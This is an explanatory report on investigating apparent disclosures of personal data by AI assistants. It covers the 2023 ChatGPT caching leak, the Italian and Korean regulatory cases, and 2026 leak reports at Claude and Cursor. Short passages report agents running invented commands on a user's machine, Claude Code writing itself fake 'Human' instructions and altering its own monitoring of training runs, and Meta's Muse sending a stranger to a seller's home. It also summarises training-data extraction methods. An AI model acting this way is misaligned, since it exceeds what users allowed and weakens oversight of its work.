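# Incident response when AI assistants may have disclosed real people's personal data

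## What a report of disclosed personal data can turn out to be

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes output personal data about people other than the user. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is secret, so a number from an old phone directory counts as much as a medical record. When someone reports such a case, the company behind the assistant has to find out what happened, stop it if it is still going on, and decide whom to tell. Security teams call this incident response. They have long practice with stolen databases and hacked accounts, but assistants add a difficulty because the text they produce may not describe a real person.

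Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a letter of complaint to a property management company. The finished letter ends with a woman's full name, a street address and a mobile number. The user has never heard of her. He sends a screenshot to the company that runs the assistant and asks whether he is looking at another customer's letter.

He could be. There are also four other explanations, and they call for quite different responses.

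### Five places the text can come from

Researchers have written most about memorization, in which a model stores a piece of its training text in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and later reproduces it. Perhaps the woman once posted her own complaint online, dozens of sites copied it, and a request for a similar letter was enough to make the model reproduce it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes training, which determines what information the weights encode, from use of the finished model, which determines what comes out. Memorization leaves almost no evidence in the record of the conversation, which shows no search or opened file. The evidence comes from searching the training data for the same string, which the developer can do, and from testing whether the same prompt produces the text again.

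The assistant may instead have looked her up. In retrieval, software around the model fetches web pages or files while it is answering and adds their text to the context, which is everything the model receives for one answer: instructions, conversation, stored memories and fetched documents. If the assistant searched for the property company and found a tenants' page with a contact person, the model may have copied her details from there. This usually leaves the best evidence of the five. OpenAI's developer documentation for web search describes an annotation that gives the address, title and location of each cited source. Ordinary users get a "Sources" button, but OpenAI warns them that citations can be incomplete or wrong, so a missing link does not rule out a web page as the source.

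The user may also have supplied the data himself and forgotten. For example, he may have uploaded a lease that still had the previous tenant's details on it. A memory feature stores facts about a user and adds them to the context of later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists its sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. A list of the personal sources behind an answer may appear below it, but that list may be incomplete, and it doesn't appear when the user shares the conversation by link. A journalist who receives the link would see the previous tenant's details and have no way to tell that they came from the user's own files.

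A cross-user leak, which the user in the example fears, is a system fault that delivers one user's data to another. It can happen without the model being involved. In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed a bug in the code that fetched cached user data, which could cause one user's request to return data left over from someone else's. Evidence of a leak would be in the server logs and in the other person's account, which should contain the same text. OpenAI had to correlate several data sources to identify the affected users.

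Finally, the model may have made the woman up, which is called confabulation or hallucination. Letters of complaint end with a name, an address and a phone number, and a model that writes plausible letters will tend to supply all of them. Confabulation leaves no direct evidence, so an investigator infers it after searching for the other four explanations and finding no evidence of them. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as that search.

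### What the screenshot leaves open

All five explanations produce the same three lines on the screen. A screenshot usually omits the details that would distinguish them: the request identifier, the searches the assistant ran and the memories it loaded. It does show where the text appeared on the page, which is occasionally enough to identify the cause. In March 2023, some users saw a stranger's name and payment address on their own subscription page. A subscription page takes its details from stored records, so a stranger's address there points to a system fault. The cause is harder to determine when the text appears inside an answer.

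Users of Cursor, a programming tool that runs on several companies' models, have repeatedly seen output that looked like another user's data. In *Cross-session content leakage*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported material that seemed to come from somebody else's project. Staff looked up the request and replied that the model had invented the file paths, code references and terminal output. They cited the "File not found" errors that all the foreign file paths had produced, but this is weak evidence, since a real path from a stranger's laptop would also fail on the reporter's machine. In *Foreign code in agent response*, another thread, staff cited session logs that tied the whole chat to the reporter's account and no other. The logs are better evidence, and together with the generic look of the code they make confabulation the more likely explanation. Still, a log of who made a request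 does not by itself establish whose data came back. After a fault in its own system, OpenAI added a check that the data returned belongs to the user who requested it.

Staff gave canardleteer the same explanation in July 2026, in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, and added that if the problem came back, it would help to turn off privacy mode before reproducing it. Settings that keep less data protect users but also leave less to investigate. At the extreme, under a contract with zero data retention, the provider keeps none of a customer's prompts and outputs, so the reporter's screenshot may be the only surviving copy of the answer.

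The sources can also mix. Nolan (2026) reported that Claude conversations users had shared by link appeared in Google results, some reportedly with names and addresses. An assistant that searches the web could in principle retrieve such a page and show one user's conversation to another. The log would show ordinary retrieval, but a user who suspected he was reading a stranger's chat would be right. Memorized text can also come from a private conversation, because OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the user's settings allow it. ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, so memory can affect what it retrieves. A single block of contact details can combine a real name from a web page with a phone number the model invented.

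If the company checks and finds that the phone number is real, the model may still have produced it by chance. In a North American number, the area code and exchange fix the first six of ten digits. A model that gets those right has ten thousand possible endings left, and in a busy exchange many of them belong to somebody. Email addresses are even easier to get right by accident, because they can often be guessed from a person's name and employer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found that models mostly recovered correct emails and phone numbers when the prompt already gave much of the answer away. When it did not, recovery fell to near zero in all 32 languages they examined. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to today's much larger assistants, but it is a good reason not to treat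 a correct detail as proof of memorization.

An assistant is very unlikely to match a real name with the right street address and mobile number by chance, but those details may already have been public. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish engineer who received calls meant for pharmacies and shops because both assistants gave out his number. Nobody has established where the number came from. A shared outside source seems likelier than a leak inside either company, because two rival companies' systems produced the same number.

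### The position paper on privacy and memorization

Published research helps with some of these possibilities more than others. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that the field has concentrated on one narrow risk while more pressing ones went unstudied. They sort incidents into five types by whose data comes out, who sees it and what the model does. They then classify 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security, by the type of incident each paper could help identify or prevent.

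| Incident type in Mireshghallah and Li | Share of papers | Nearest of the five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage via regurgitation | 48.4% | Memorization |
| Direct chat leakage via uninformed consent or compromised provider | 43.6% | Cross-user leak, together with hacks, share links and court orders |
| Indirect attribute inference | 5.8% | None; the model works out a trait, such as a location from a photo |
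| Indirect chat and context leakage via input-output flow | 2.0% | The user's own context or memory, and retrieval from private files |
| Direct attribute aggregation | 0.2% | Retrieval from the public web |

The top two rows make up 92%. The last row amounts to two or three papers in ten years.

The small shares are uncertain. Mireshghallah and Li used the model GPT-4.1 to sort the papers, and its labels matched human labels 96% of the time in a sample of 50. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,322 labels would be wrong, which is about twice the size of the context-leakage class. Such errors are far too few to explain the overall imbalance. The imbalance also varies by field, with the three neglected types making up 4.4% of papers at machine learning conferences, 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language processing conferences.

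Much of the research counted in the 43.6% concerns ways to keep data off a central server, such as training on users' devices or computing on encrypted text. Mireshghallah and Li themselves say that this research falls short of the real problem, because most assistants do collect chats centrally. It is of little use to a company that already holds the chats and is investigating a screenshot it has just received.

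The paper treats verbatim repetition of pre-training data (the huge web collections that a model learns from first) as an overrated threat, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times. It treats fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and more specific collections, as a much more serious risk, and cites work in which fine-tuning raised memorization from a baseline of 0–5% to 60–75%. Fine-tuning data often includes text from users. If the paper is right, an investigator who suspects memorization should search the fine-tuning data as well as the web crawl.

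Mireshghallah and Li's scheme has no category for confabulation. That makes sense for a classification of how existing data gets out, but people who answer reports also need to consider confabulation, since "the model made it up" is a common reply and sometimes the true one. The 92% figure also doesn't measure how often each explanation turns out to be correct, because Mireshghallah and Li counted papers and only collected examples of incidents. Counting incidents by cause would take a different and harder study, since it would need companies' internal findings.

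### The people and the stages

The reporter is whoever tells the company, such as the user, a journalist or a researcher. The data subject is the person the data is about, who in the example is the woman at the foot of the letter. She may have no account with the company and may not know that any of this has happened. Sometimes the data subject is the user. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer the seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

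The evidence needed to investigate a report is often split between two companies. The model developer trains the model and holds the training data. A second company may build a product on that model and hold the accounts, the stored files and the record of what went into the context. Neither can examine all five explanations alone. European data protection law (the GDPR) instead distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Which role each company has depends on the product and the contract.

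Security teams in many countries use incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers far more than reports of disclosed personal data, but five of its activities apply to them.

Staff first triage a report by checking whether an incident has occurred, then estimating its severity and urgency. The guide recommends that organizations give outsiders a way to report problems, take those reports seriously, and not handle incidents simply in the order they arrive. Nearly all its examples of incidents involve an attacker, and none resembles a letter with an unexplained signature. For an AI assistant, determining whether an incident has occurred can take longer than the rest of the response.

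Containment means stopping further disclosure. It often has to begin before anyone knows the cause, even though the right measure depends on the cause. Taking the whole service offline, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in March 2023, suits a leak between users but would be excessive for one invented phone number. A filter that blocks the woman's number in all answers takes little effort and helps under several of the possible explanations. Containment can also destroy evidence. A worried user may delete the chat and the saved memory before anyone has looked at them, and OpenAI keeps logs of deleted memories for at most 30 days.

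Investigators establish what happened, why, and how large the incident was. Nelson and colleagues say that size is one of the hardest things to determine, and warn that a superficial search leads teams to underestimate it. In the example, the company would want to know whether other users received the woman's details and whether other people's details were disclosed in the same way.

Notification means formally informing the people affected and, where the law requires it, the authorities. The guide lists customers, employees, partners, regulators "or others", and the woman in the letter falls under "others". To reach her, the company may have to use the phone number it should not have disclosed. Whether it has a legal duty to notify her depends partly on how the model produced the number, because a "personal data breach" under the GDPR requires a breach of security, and it is not obvious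 that an invented number involves one.

In a review, teams turn the findings into changes. The 2012 edition of the guide put review at the end of a cycle, but the 2025 edition says teams should often share lessons as soon as they identify them, because recovery can now take weeks or months. Before the first report arrives, it is worth starting to record which pages, files and memories go into each of the assistant's answers, and keeping those records for as long as the privacy terms allow, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

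## The ChatGPT caching fault of March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT found the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history. This was a real leak between users, and it remains the best-documented one in an AI assistant. OpenAI published a technical account four days later, and regulators in Italy and South Korea later investigated. The leak came from a fault in ordinary server code, of a kind any busy website might run, and the language model played no part in it.

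### How one user's data reached another

ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that they did not have to query the main database for every request. An open-source library called redis-py managed the servers' shared pool of open connections to Redis. A server took a connection from the pool for one user's request, then returned it for the next user's.

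Each connection behaved like a pair of queues. Requests went in, answers came out in the same order, and the order was all that matched an answer to its request. OpenAI explained how this went wrong. With two invented users, Ana and Ben, it runs like this:

1. Ana opens a page. The server borrows a connection and asks Redis for her record.
2. Something cancels the request after it has gone out but before the server has read the answer.
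3. The connection goes back into the pool with Ana's answer still waiting in it.
4. Ben opens a page. The server borrows the same connection, asks for Ben's record and reads the first answer in the queue, which is Ana's.

Ben's own answer is now the one left waiting, so a single cancellation could in principle put several later users out of step.

Most of the time nothing leaked. If Ana's leftover answer was a list of chat titles and the server was expecting a billing record, the server returned an error and Ben had to try again. Data reached the wrong person only when the leftover answer was of the type the server expected. Ana's list of chat titles was the same type as Ben's, and the server didn't check whose list it had received until OpenAI added that check afterwards.

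The bug was already in the library, but it became an incident at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, when a server change by OpenAI inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests. From then on, each connection had a small probability of returning bad data, so someone who tried to confirm a report by reloading the same page would probably have seen their own data or an error.

### From the first report to the emails

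The fault had been active for almost seven hours when OpenAI heard about it. A user reported something odd at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. The exposure ended at 10 a.m. OpenAI took the whole service offline and fixed the problem the same day. It restored ChatGPT first and the chat history later, with a few hours of history missing.

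Users had noticed other people's chat titles in their histories. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both people were active at around the same time. Only on further investigation did OpenAI find a more serious problem, which was that the same bug may have shown strangers the payment details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version launched seven weeks earlier. These details were first and last name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. Full card numbers did not leak.

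Another subscriber could have seen these details by opening the "Manage my subscription" page between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. The system also sent some of the subscription confirmation emails from those nine hours to the wrong users. The emails contained only the card type and last four digits, but they stay in a stranger's inbox after the company has fixed the fault, whereas the web page is gone once the user reloads it.

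OpenAI said that another user could have seen the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during the nine hours. It believed that the number whose details were actually seen was extremely low. The 1.2% figure excludes users of the free version, and OpenAI published no figure for the chat titles. A reader commenting on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* objected that breach notices should give numbers of people instead of percentages. OpenAI could have done this, because it had already given Ireland's regulator a count for each EU country, including 440 people in Italy.

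OpenAI traced the affected users and ran a program over its logs to confirm that only the right user could see each message. On 24 March it emailed everyone whose payment details the fault might have exposed.

The library may have taken longer to repair than OpenAI's announcement suggests. OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch and wrote that the bug was fixed. But selfboot.cn (2023), an engineering blog, describes many discussions and attempted fixes, and a developer commenting on the flyingpenguin post could still reproduce the problem in version 4.5.3. This probably mattered little to ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI's new check should catch another user's record even if the library still has the bug.

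### Whether telling Ireland was enough

Italy's regulator, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. By then it was also concerned about training data, inaccurate answers and the lack of age checks. It suspended the ban on 11 April, subject to conditions. In decision 755 of 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, only about 2% of which was for how OpenAI had handled the leak.

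| Infringement found by the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|
| No documented legal basis before training began, poor privacy notices, no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run a public information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 leak | €320,000 |

Article 33 of the GDPR normally gives a company 72 hours to notify the competent authority of a personal data breach. OpenAI notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, and the Garante accepted that this was within the 72 hours. The dispute was about whether the Irish commission was the competent authority.

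Under the EU's one-stop shop arrangement, if a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's data protection authority leads on cross-border cases and coordinates with the others. A company with no EU establishment has to deal separately with the authority of every member state in which it operates.

OpenAI argued that it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary as its only establishment in the EU. It had told the Irish authority how many people might be affected in each country, and had assumed in good faith that the authority would share this with the other regulators. The Irish authority sent follow-up questions on 13 April, which OpenAI answered on 27 April. The published decision blacks out five other points of OpenAI's defence on notification, so its case may have been stronger than the published text shows.

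The Garante replied that the one-stop shop did not apply to a company without an EU establishment. An establishment must be a real and lasting operation, so paperwork alone does not create one. In any case, OpenAI admitted that the Irish company did not exist on the day of the leak. OpenAI should therefore have notified every EU authority whose residents were affected.

The Garante seems to have had the better argument about the rules as they applied that week, but OpenAI's conduct was closer to notifying the wrong regulator than to hiding a breach. The Garante largely accepted this. It rated the infringement as low in seriousness because few Italians were involved, the data was of an ordinary kind, and OpenAI had acted quickly and told one regulator.

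The GDPR requires a company to inform the individuals affected by a breach only when it poses a high risk to them. In its charges, the Garante treated OpenAI's emails to users as an implied admission that this breach posed a high risk. OpenAI answered that it had not considered the risk high and had sent the emails voluntarily. The final findings describe the emails as voluntary and do not rely on the supposed admission. This is the better outcome, because a company that expects such emails to count against it has a reason not to send them.

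The decision is less reliable on the technical cause. In it, the Garante attributes the fault to a configuration problem in the system that distributes prompts and answers, which copied some of them into other users' queues. This does not explain how billing details were exposed, but OpenAI's account does. The closing order also lists Article 32, which concerns security, although the findings concern Article 33. This looks like a mistake, since the Garante never charged OpenAI with inadequate security.

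### The annulment in Rome

OpenAI challenged the fine, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole decision, ruling that the Garante had lost the power to make it. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's data protection regulators together. Under that opinion, if a company acquires an EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the authority of that country. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it decided them.

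The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements. Missing a deadline in March 2023 was a completed infringement, it said, so the case should stay in Italy. The court found no legal basis for the distinction. The opinion says it "mainly" concerns continuing infringements, which does not exclude others. The court also saw a practical problem, because regulators would have to investigate how long an infringement had lasted before they knew which of them should handle it. It added that other European authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

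The fourth of OpenAI's ten grounds contested the finding on notification. The court annulled the decision on the first ground and did not consider the others, so it did not decide whether notifying Ireland alone was enough. However, it accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, and it treated OpenAI as established in Ireland from that February, when the establishment was recognised. If the one-stop shop began to apply only then, it is hard to see why it would have covered a notice sent eleven months earlier.

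### South Korea's 24-hour limit

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had dealt with the same leak much faster. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of learning of it. The leak exposed 687 Korean users, according to the Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. The notice OpenAI sent to Ireland on the third day would have missed the 24-hour limit even if OpenAI had sent it to the right authority.

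After technical reviews, the Commission (PIPC) concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of a company, so it imposed no penalty for the bug itself. Its fine works out at about $4 for each exposed user in South Korea, compared with €727 for each one in Italy for much the same omission. By 2026, PIPC was applying a 72-hour limit in a case against the retailer GS Retail.

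### Why OpenAI could trace the leak

OpenAI emailed the people affected four days after the first user's report. It helped that the fault had a definite cause. Nobody could predict which user would get the wrong data, but once engineers had found the bug, they knew it could have affected anything the servers had fetched through those connections since 1 a.m. That is probably how a complaint about chat titles led them to the billing page without any user having to report a problem there.

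The engineers also did not have to establish whether the people were real, because each misdirected record was stored under one account, and each account had an email address. A company investigating the letter of complaint with a stranger's name at the bottom may have no matching record and no account holder to contact.

OpenAI could not fully determine what had happened before 20 March, because the bug already existed and some requests fail even on ordinary days. It wrote that subscribers might have seen each other's details before that date, although it had confirmed no such case. It then improved its logging so that it could tell if the fault came back.

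## Reports in 2026 of seeing another user's conversation

In 2026, users of Claude, Cursor and Instinct reported seeing what looked like other people's work. There is much less public evidence for these reports than for the 2023 leak, and each dispute is over whether a server delivered a stranger's data or the model generated fictitious content.

### Claude's "elevated errors" on 5 June

On 5 June 2026, large numbers of requests to Claude began to fail. During the fault, several developers said that the Claude API, which other software uses to access the model, had returned answers unrelated to their prompts. The news site TechRound quoted Moritz Wallawitsch, an AI specialist at RogoAI, who wrote that "their API is leaking customer data". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”*, described a screenshot of a Claude window where a user had found an unfamiliar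 task to write an article about sport in Colombia.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, called the event "elevated errors" on its status page. IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) reproduces the updates, which cover success rates and affected models but do not mention customer data. The final incident report did not mention it either, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). TechRound wrote that Anthropic said the leak claim was under investigation, but that may only restate the first status update, which read in full, "We are currently investigating this issue."

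In any case, a success rate would not have shown whether users received other people's conversations. It normally counts requests that returned without an error, so it would include a complete answer sent to the wrong customer.

The recovery times are uncertain because Anthropic's statements conflict. At 15:43 UTC, it wrote that all its models except Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had recovered, but in its final report it gave recovery times of 16:23 for Sonnet 4.6 and 17:29 for Opus 4.5. Anyone checking whether a screenshot was taken during the fault should use the later times.

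The fullest public case for a leak is *AI API security* (2026), a blog post by cside, which sells browser security software and promotes it there. Several developers said they had ruled out bugs in their own code, and in one widely shared example a person's task appeared inside an unrelated user's response. cside judged the reports consistent with a leak but noted that Anthropic had not confirmed one. It updated the post in August without changing that assessment, although a closing note dates the information to 5 June.

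cside did not publish the screenshots, because they seemed to contain another customer's prompt and output. This was responsible, but it also kept readers from checking the text. The story grew in the retelling, too. cside wrote that providers use "elevated errors" for anything from timeouts to malformed responses. 新智元 credited cside with a longer list, which included handing you someone else's data.

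None of these accounts includes a second customer who recognised the text, or a request identifier that outsiders could ask Anthropic about. The best evidence for a leak is that several people reported the same thing during a known fault, which suggests that something went wrong on the servers. However, a server fault could also have lost or garbled prompts on their way to the model, and a model that receives a garbled prompt may well start writing about an unrelated subject, such as sport in Colombia. Nobody has publicly established which of these happened.

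### A Minecraft temple and a financial document

In early July, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that during a session on a company's enterprise account, the assistant had begun describing a temple in the video game Minecraft, which was unrelated to the task. The user later added that the same thing had happened in the Claude mobile app on the same account. Both sessions used the model Sonnet 5, and both times the unrelated text appeared in the first response after a pause of more than five minutes.

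The reporter also found a possible trigger, a file called minecraft.py that appeared earlier in the session when Claude listed the files of a Python installation. The file belongs to a common package that colours source code for display. Someone else suggested that the trigger was a function called "unmarkBlock", since Minecraft is a game about blocks.

The word "minecraft" was already in the reporter's own context, which modestly favours confabulation. If the temple came from a stranger's session, that would be a coincidence. But a long programming session contains thousands of names, and people who search it afterwards for a connection to a popular topic will often find one. The reporter wondered whether a coworker had been discussing Minecraft in another session. That would have been worth asking, because a provider may share cached material within one customer's organisation. Nobody in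 the public discussion produced a matching conversation.

In September, a user of the startup Instinct's personal agent reported that it had displayed a stranger's financial document. A document can be easier to investigate than a stray paragraph because personal agents often work with stored files and connected accounts, and a stored file has an owner, a creation date and usually a record of who opened it. If such a file exists, the next step is to find out how the agent got access to it. Someone may simply have shared it with the wrong person. If the agent only displayed text laid out like a bank statement, the model may have invented it, since bank statements follow a regular format that is easy to imitate.

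### What Cursor's staff checked

The three threads on Cursor's forum contain more technical detail. Staff blamed confabulation each time, but after different amounts of checking.

The user in *Cross-session content leakage* was running a March version of Cursor and had asked about a serial port. The answer contained foreign commands, and Cursor ran several of them on the user's computer. Cursor staff first called this a known issue with the model that "auto" mode had picked. After the user objected that Cursor gave everyone this reply, staff traced the request and found that the session had run on one host under one user, with no other sessions mixed in. They also conceded that running invented commands was a problem whatever their source. The user accepted the explanation.

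*Foreign code in agent response*, from June, describes an answer that began correctly with code for the user's web form, then switched to a tutorial for a finance app built with different tools. After checking the session logs, staff invited the user to come back with anything that looked like real private data. He was not persuaded, and wrote that he had seen models insert a few lines of the wrong code before, but this time the whole response changed while he was watching, and it felt like wiretapping.

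canardleteer got a denial before anyone had looked at the logs. Staff wrote that there had been no leak, and in the same message offered to take a closer look if it happened again and the user sent a conversation ID. The user asked how they could know. Staff repeated their conclusion, adding that models can invent very specific names, paths and projects. They may well have been right, but at that point they had only a general fact about models and no evidence about this session.

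canardleteer then published a trace of the session. Claims about leaks rarely come with one, and it narrows the possibilities:

- The assistant was working normally on a Rust project, reading and editing the user's own files.
- With no new message from the user, it tried to open a file in a stranger's Mac home directory, part of an online shop project in Chinese.
- When that failed, it searched for the file by name and then looked in an iCloud folder, whose name refers to the development of "blind box" products.
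- It tried two files on a Windows drive, from what appears to be a chat administration tool.
- It finished with a design document in Chinese for the shop.

Another forum member had suggested checking whether the material first appeared in a search result. It did not, since the trace contains no web search and the only file search that touched the foreign project came after the assistant had already named it. Retrieval is therefore an unlikely source, but it is still unclear whether the model invented the first path or a server fault put a stranger's text into its input or output.

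The mixture of Mac and Windows paths is some evidence of confabulation, because one stranger's session would more likely contain paths from one computer. A single leaked response could explain the first path, and the model would then continue from whatever was in its context, but this does not readily explain the Windows files. Staff eventually opened a ticket, but in the last message on the thread, canardleteer was still asking for the ticket number and had not received a security acknowledgement promised within five business days.

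All three users had left Cursor in auto mode. This is consistent with either a problem in one model that auto mode often selects or a fault in the system that selects models.

### How servers can swap answers

Many customers share the machines that run a large model. A request passes through load balancers, routers, gateways and queues, and each keeps track of which answer belongs to which caller. If a gateway treats a routine status message as an answer, it can fall one answer behind, as the reused connections did in 2023. Each caller then receives the reply to the previous caller's prompt.

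An engineer posting anonymously in the Minecraft discussion described this same fault at one very large provider, which had sent its customers a proper post-mortem. The engineer wrote that a second provider had also swapped responses and never explained why. One fault reportedly affected Claude models and the other GPT models. These claims are unverified. If they are true, such swaps happen without becoming public, and the fault can lie with a company that hosts the model rather than with its developer.

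Caches are another possible cause. Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so providers store the results for its opening section and reuse them when a later request begins with identical text. The system looks up these results with a key computed from that text. If a bug gave two users' different openings the same key, the model would answer one user's request using the start of the other's prompt.

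Batching carries a similar risk. The chips that run the model process several customers' requests at once, and the software must match each result to the right request. A mistake at that step could send one customer's answer to another. Because assistants send answers in small pieces, the misdirected text could begin in the middle of a sentence.

These faults would look somewhat different to the user. A gateway that is one answer behind would normally deliver a whole answer without the question that prompted it. That fault does not easily explain the June thread on Cursor's forum, where the answer began correctly, or the Claude report in which a stranger's task appeared inside the response. A batching fault, a cache fault or a model that writes its own user messages might explain both.

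### How a model can invent a user

Chat software joins the messages in a conversation into one long text, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's reply should start. The model then predicts what text comes next. In normal use, the user's turn is already complete, so the model produces a reply.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, only the marker that opens the user's turn, with no message after it. The model wrote a plausible user request. They then added the marker for the assistant's reply, and the model answered the request it had just written. Repeating this produced 4 million requests with answers. The smaller of the two models they used wrote 3 million of these in 206 hours of chip time.

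More than half of the requests were for information, and most of the rest concerned creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. An article about sport in Colombia would not stand out among them. Xu and colleagues could also extend a conversation by adding another user marker after the reply, though the smaller model sometimes failed to stay in the user's role. The method works on models from several developers, even when training has scored a model only on the assistant's replies. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models still retain an implicit memory of what users' requests look like.

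Magpie shows that models can do this easily, but not that it happened on 5 June. Xu and colleagues removed the user's message on purpose, and an assistant in normal use should always receive one. But commercial assistants sometimes behave similarly. *What Claude Saw Below*, an essay by a Claude user, describes prompts that ended in a horizontal rule or a heading mark, as if more text were to follow. Claude sometimes continued them with what looked like another user's prompt. One of these was a request for a darker version of a story about a duck, with the writer's name at the end. The essayist thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that these were leaked private data, but could not rule it out.

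Some of the continuations in *What Claude saw below*, including an invented dialogue about a paper the essayist had helped write, drew on the essayist's saved memory. Such details are useful to an investigator because a stranger's conversation would be unlikely to mention the projects of the person reporting it.

Invented user messages have also appeared in ordinary work. In April 2026, LessWrong user Young reported that Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message labelled "Human" while monitoring training runs on its own. It then followed the instructions in that message and sometimes changed how it monitored the runs.

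A server fault could produce the same effect by damaging the input. Anthropic has described a bug in Claude Code that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from the requests it received. Claude gradually lost track of why it was doing the task, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The bug also caused cache misses, in which the system found no stored results to reuse. Anthropic did not report that it produced strangers' conversations, but it makes the Minecraft report easier to understand, because the strange text there also came after a cache miss. If the system loads too little of the conversation when it rebuilds the input, the model may make up what is missing.

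Even if a company is right that the model generated the text and nothing leaked, it may still have a fault to fix, and it may still have disclosed somebody's data. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models given almost no input. Some of the repetitive output from Llama models contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers used chat markers to draw text out of models whose later training data is public, then searched that data for the closest match. Many outputs were identical or very close to real training examples.

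If a developer trains on its users' chats, a message that seems invented could therefore be one that a real person typed months earlier. That experiment covered only two open projects and counted texts with a similar meaning as matches, so it does not show how often this happens in commercial assistants. But it gives investigators a reason to search the training data before telling the person who reported the message that nobody wrote it.

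Kwon and Zou also found that models tend to write about particular subjects when the prompt doesn't specify one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%, while Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice questions. A company could collect such a profile for its own assistant. A stray passage on one of the assistant's usual subjects would be a little more likely to be invented.

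### Why the assistant's own explanation is not evidence

Worried users tend to ask the assistant what happened. When canardleteer did, the model replied that some details were "oddly specific for pure invention" and looked more like text pasted in from elsewhere. It also advised reporting the problem.

The model could not check whether the foreign paths were a leak, because it cannot see the server's logs, other accounts or how its answer reached the screen. It has only the text in its context, which by then included the paths and a question suggesting that they might be a leak. From that text it generated a plausible analysis. If the user had asked whether the paths might be a hallucination, it could have generated an equally plausible analysis of that. A company should therefore give a model's statement that a leak occurred no more weight than a statement that none did.

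Models are also unreliable about who wrote what. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) describes Claude sending messages to itself and then attributing them to the user, which he regards as a separate bug from hallucination. An assistant that makes this mistake could confidently state that a passage came from outside when it had written the passage itself.

The assistant can still help in a limited way by repeating text from its context for an engineer to compare with the stored input.

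### Tests that separate a leak from an invention

The company can run five tests that depend on its own records and do not rely on how convincing the text looks.

| Test | Favours a leak | Favours confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the request identifier | The user received different text from what the model generated for that request | The model generated the same text that the user received |
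| Search other accounts | Another account contains the same long passage from the same few minutes | A nearly complete search finds no match |
| Check the cache record | The request reused results from a stranger's different prompt | The request reused nothing |
| Replay the exact input | The input is intact and many repeats produce nothing strange | The input is empty or damaged and repeats produce similar inventions |
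| Look for the named people and files | They exist only in another customer's private data | They do not exist anywhere |

An investigation should start with the request identifier, which lets engineers find the other records, so people who report an incident can help by saving it. VPNCentral advises companies that use the Claude API to log the identifier, time, model and status code of each request, and cside notes that customers who store nothing cannot tell a model error from a response generated for someone else. If the logs show that the model generated the text the user saw for this request, the answer was not swapped on its way back to the user. Engineers then have to read the model's input, because another person's text may have entered there.

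Cursor's session logs would probably show if two sessions were mixed up on its own servers, but they might not show a mix-up at another company running the model. To rule that out, Cursor would need that company's record of what the model generated.

A cache miss is strong evidence that the model did not continue from a stranger's cached prompt, because the system computed everything afresh. It is not evidence against a swapped response at the gateway or a batching error. In the Minecraft case, the reporter presented the cache miss as a common factor in both sessions. This is a useful lead, but it makes a cache leak less likely.

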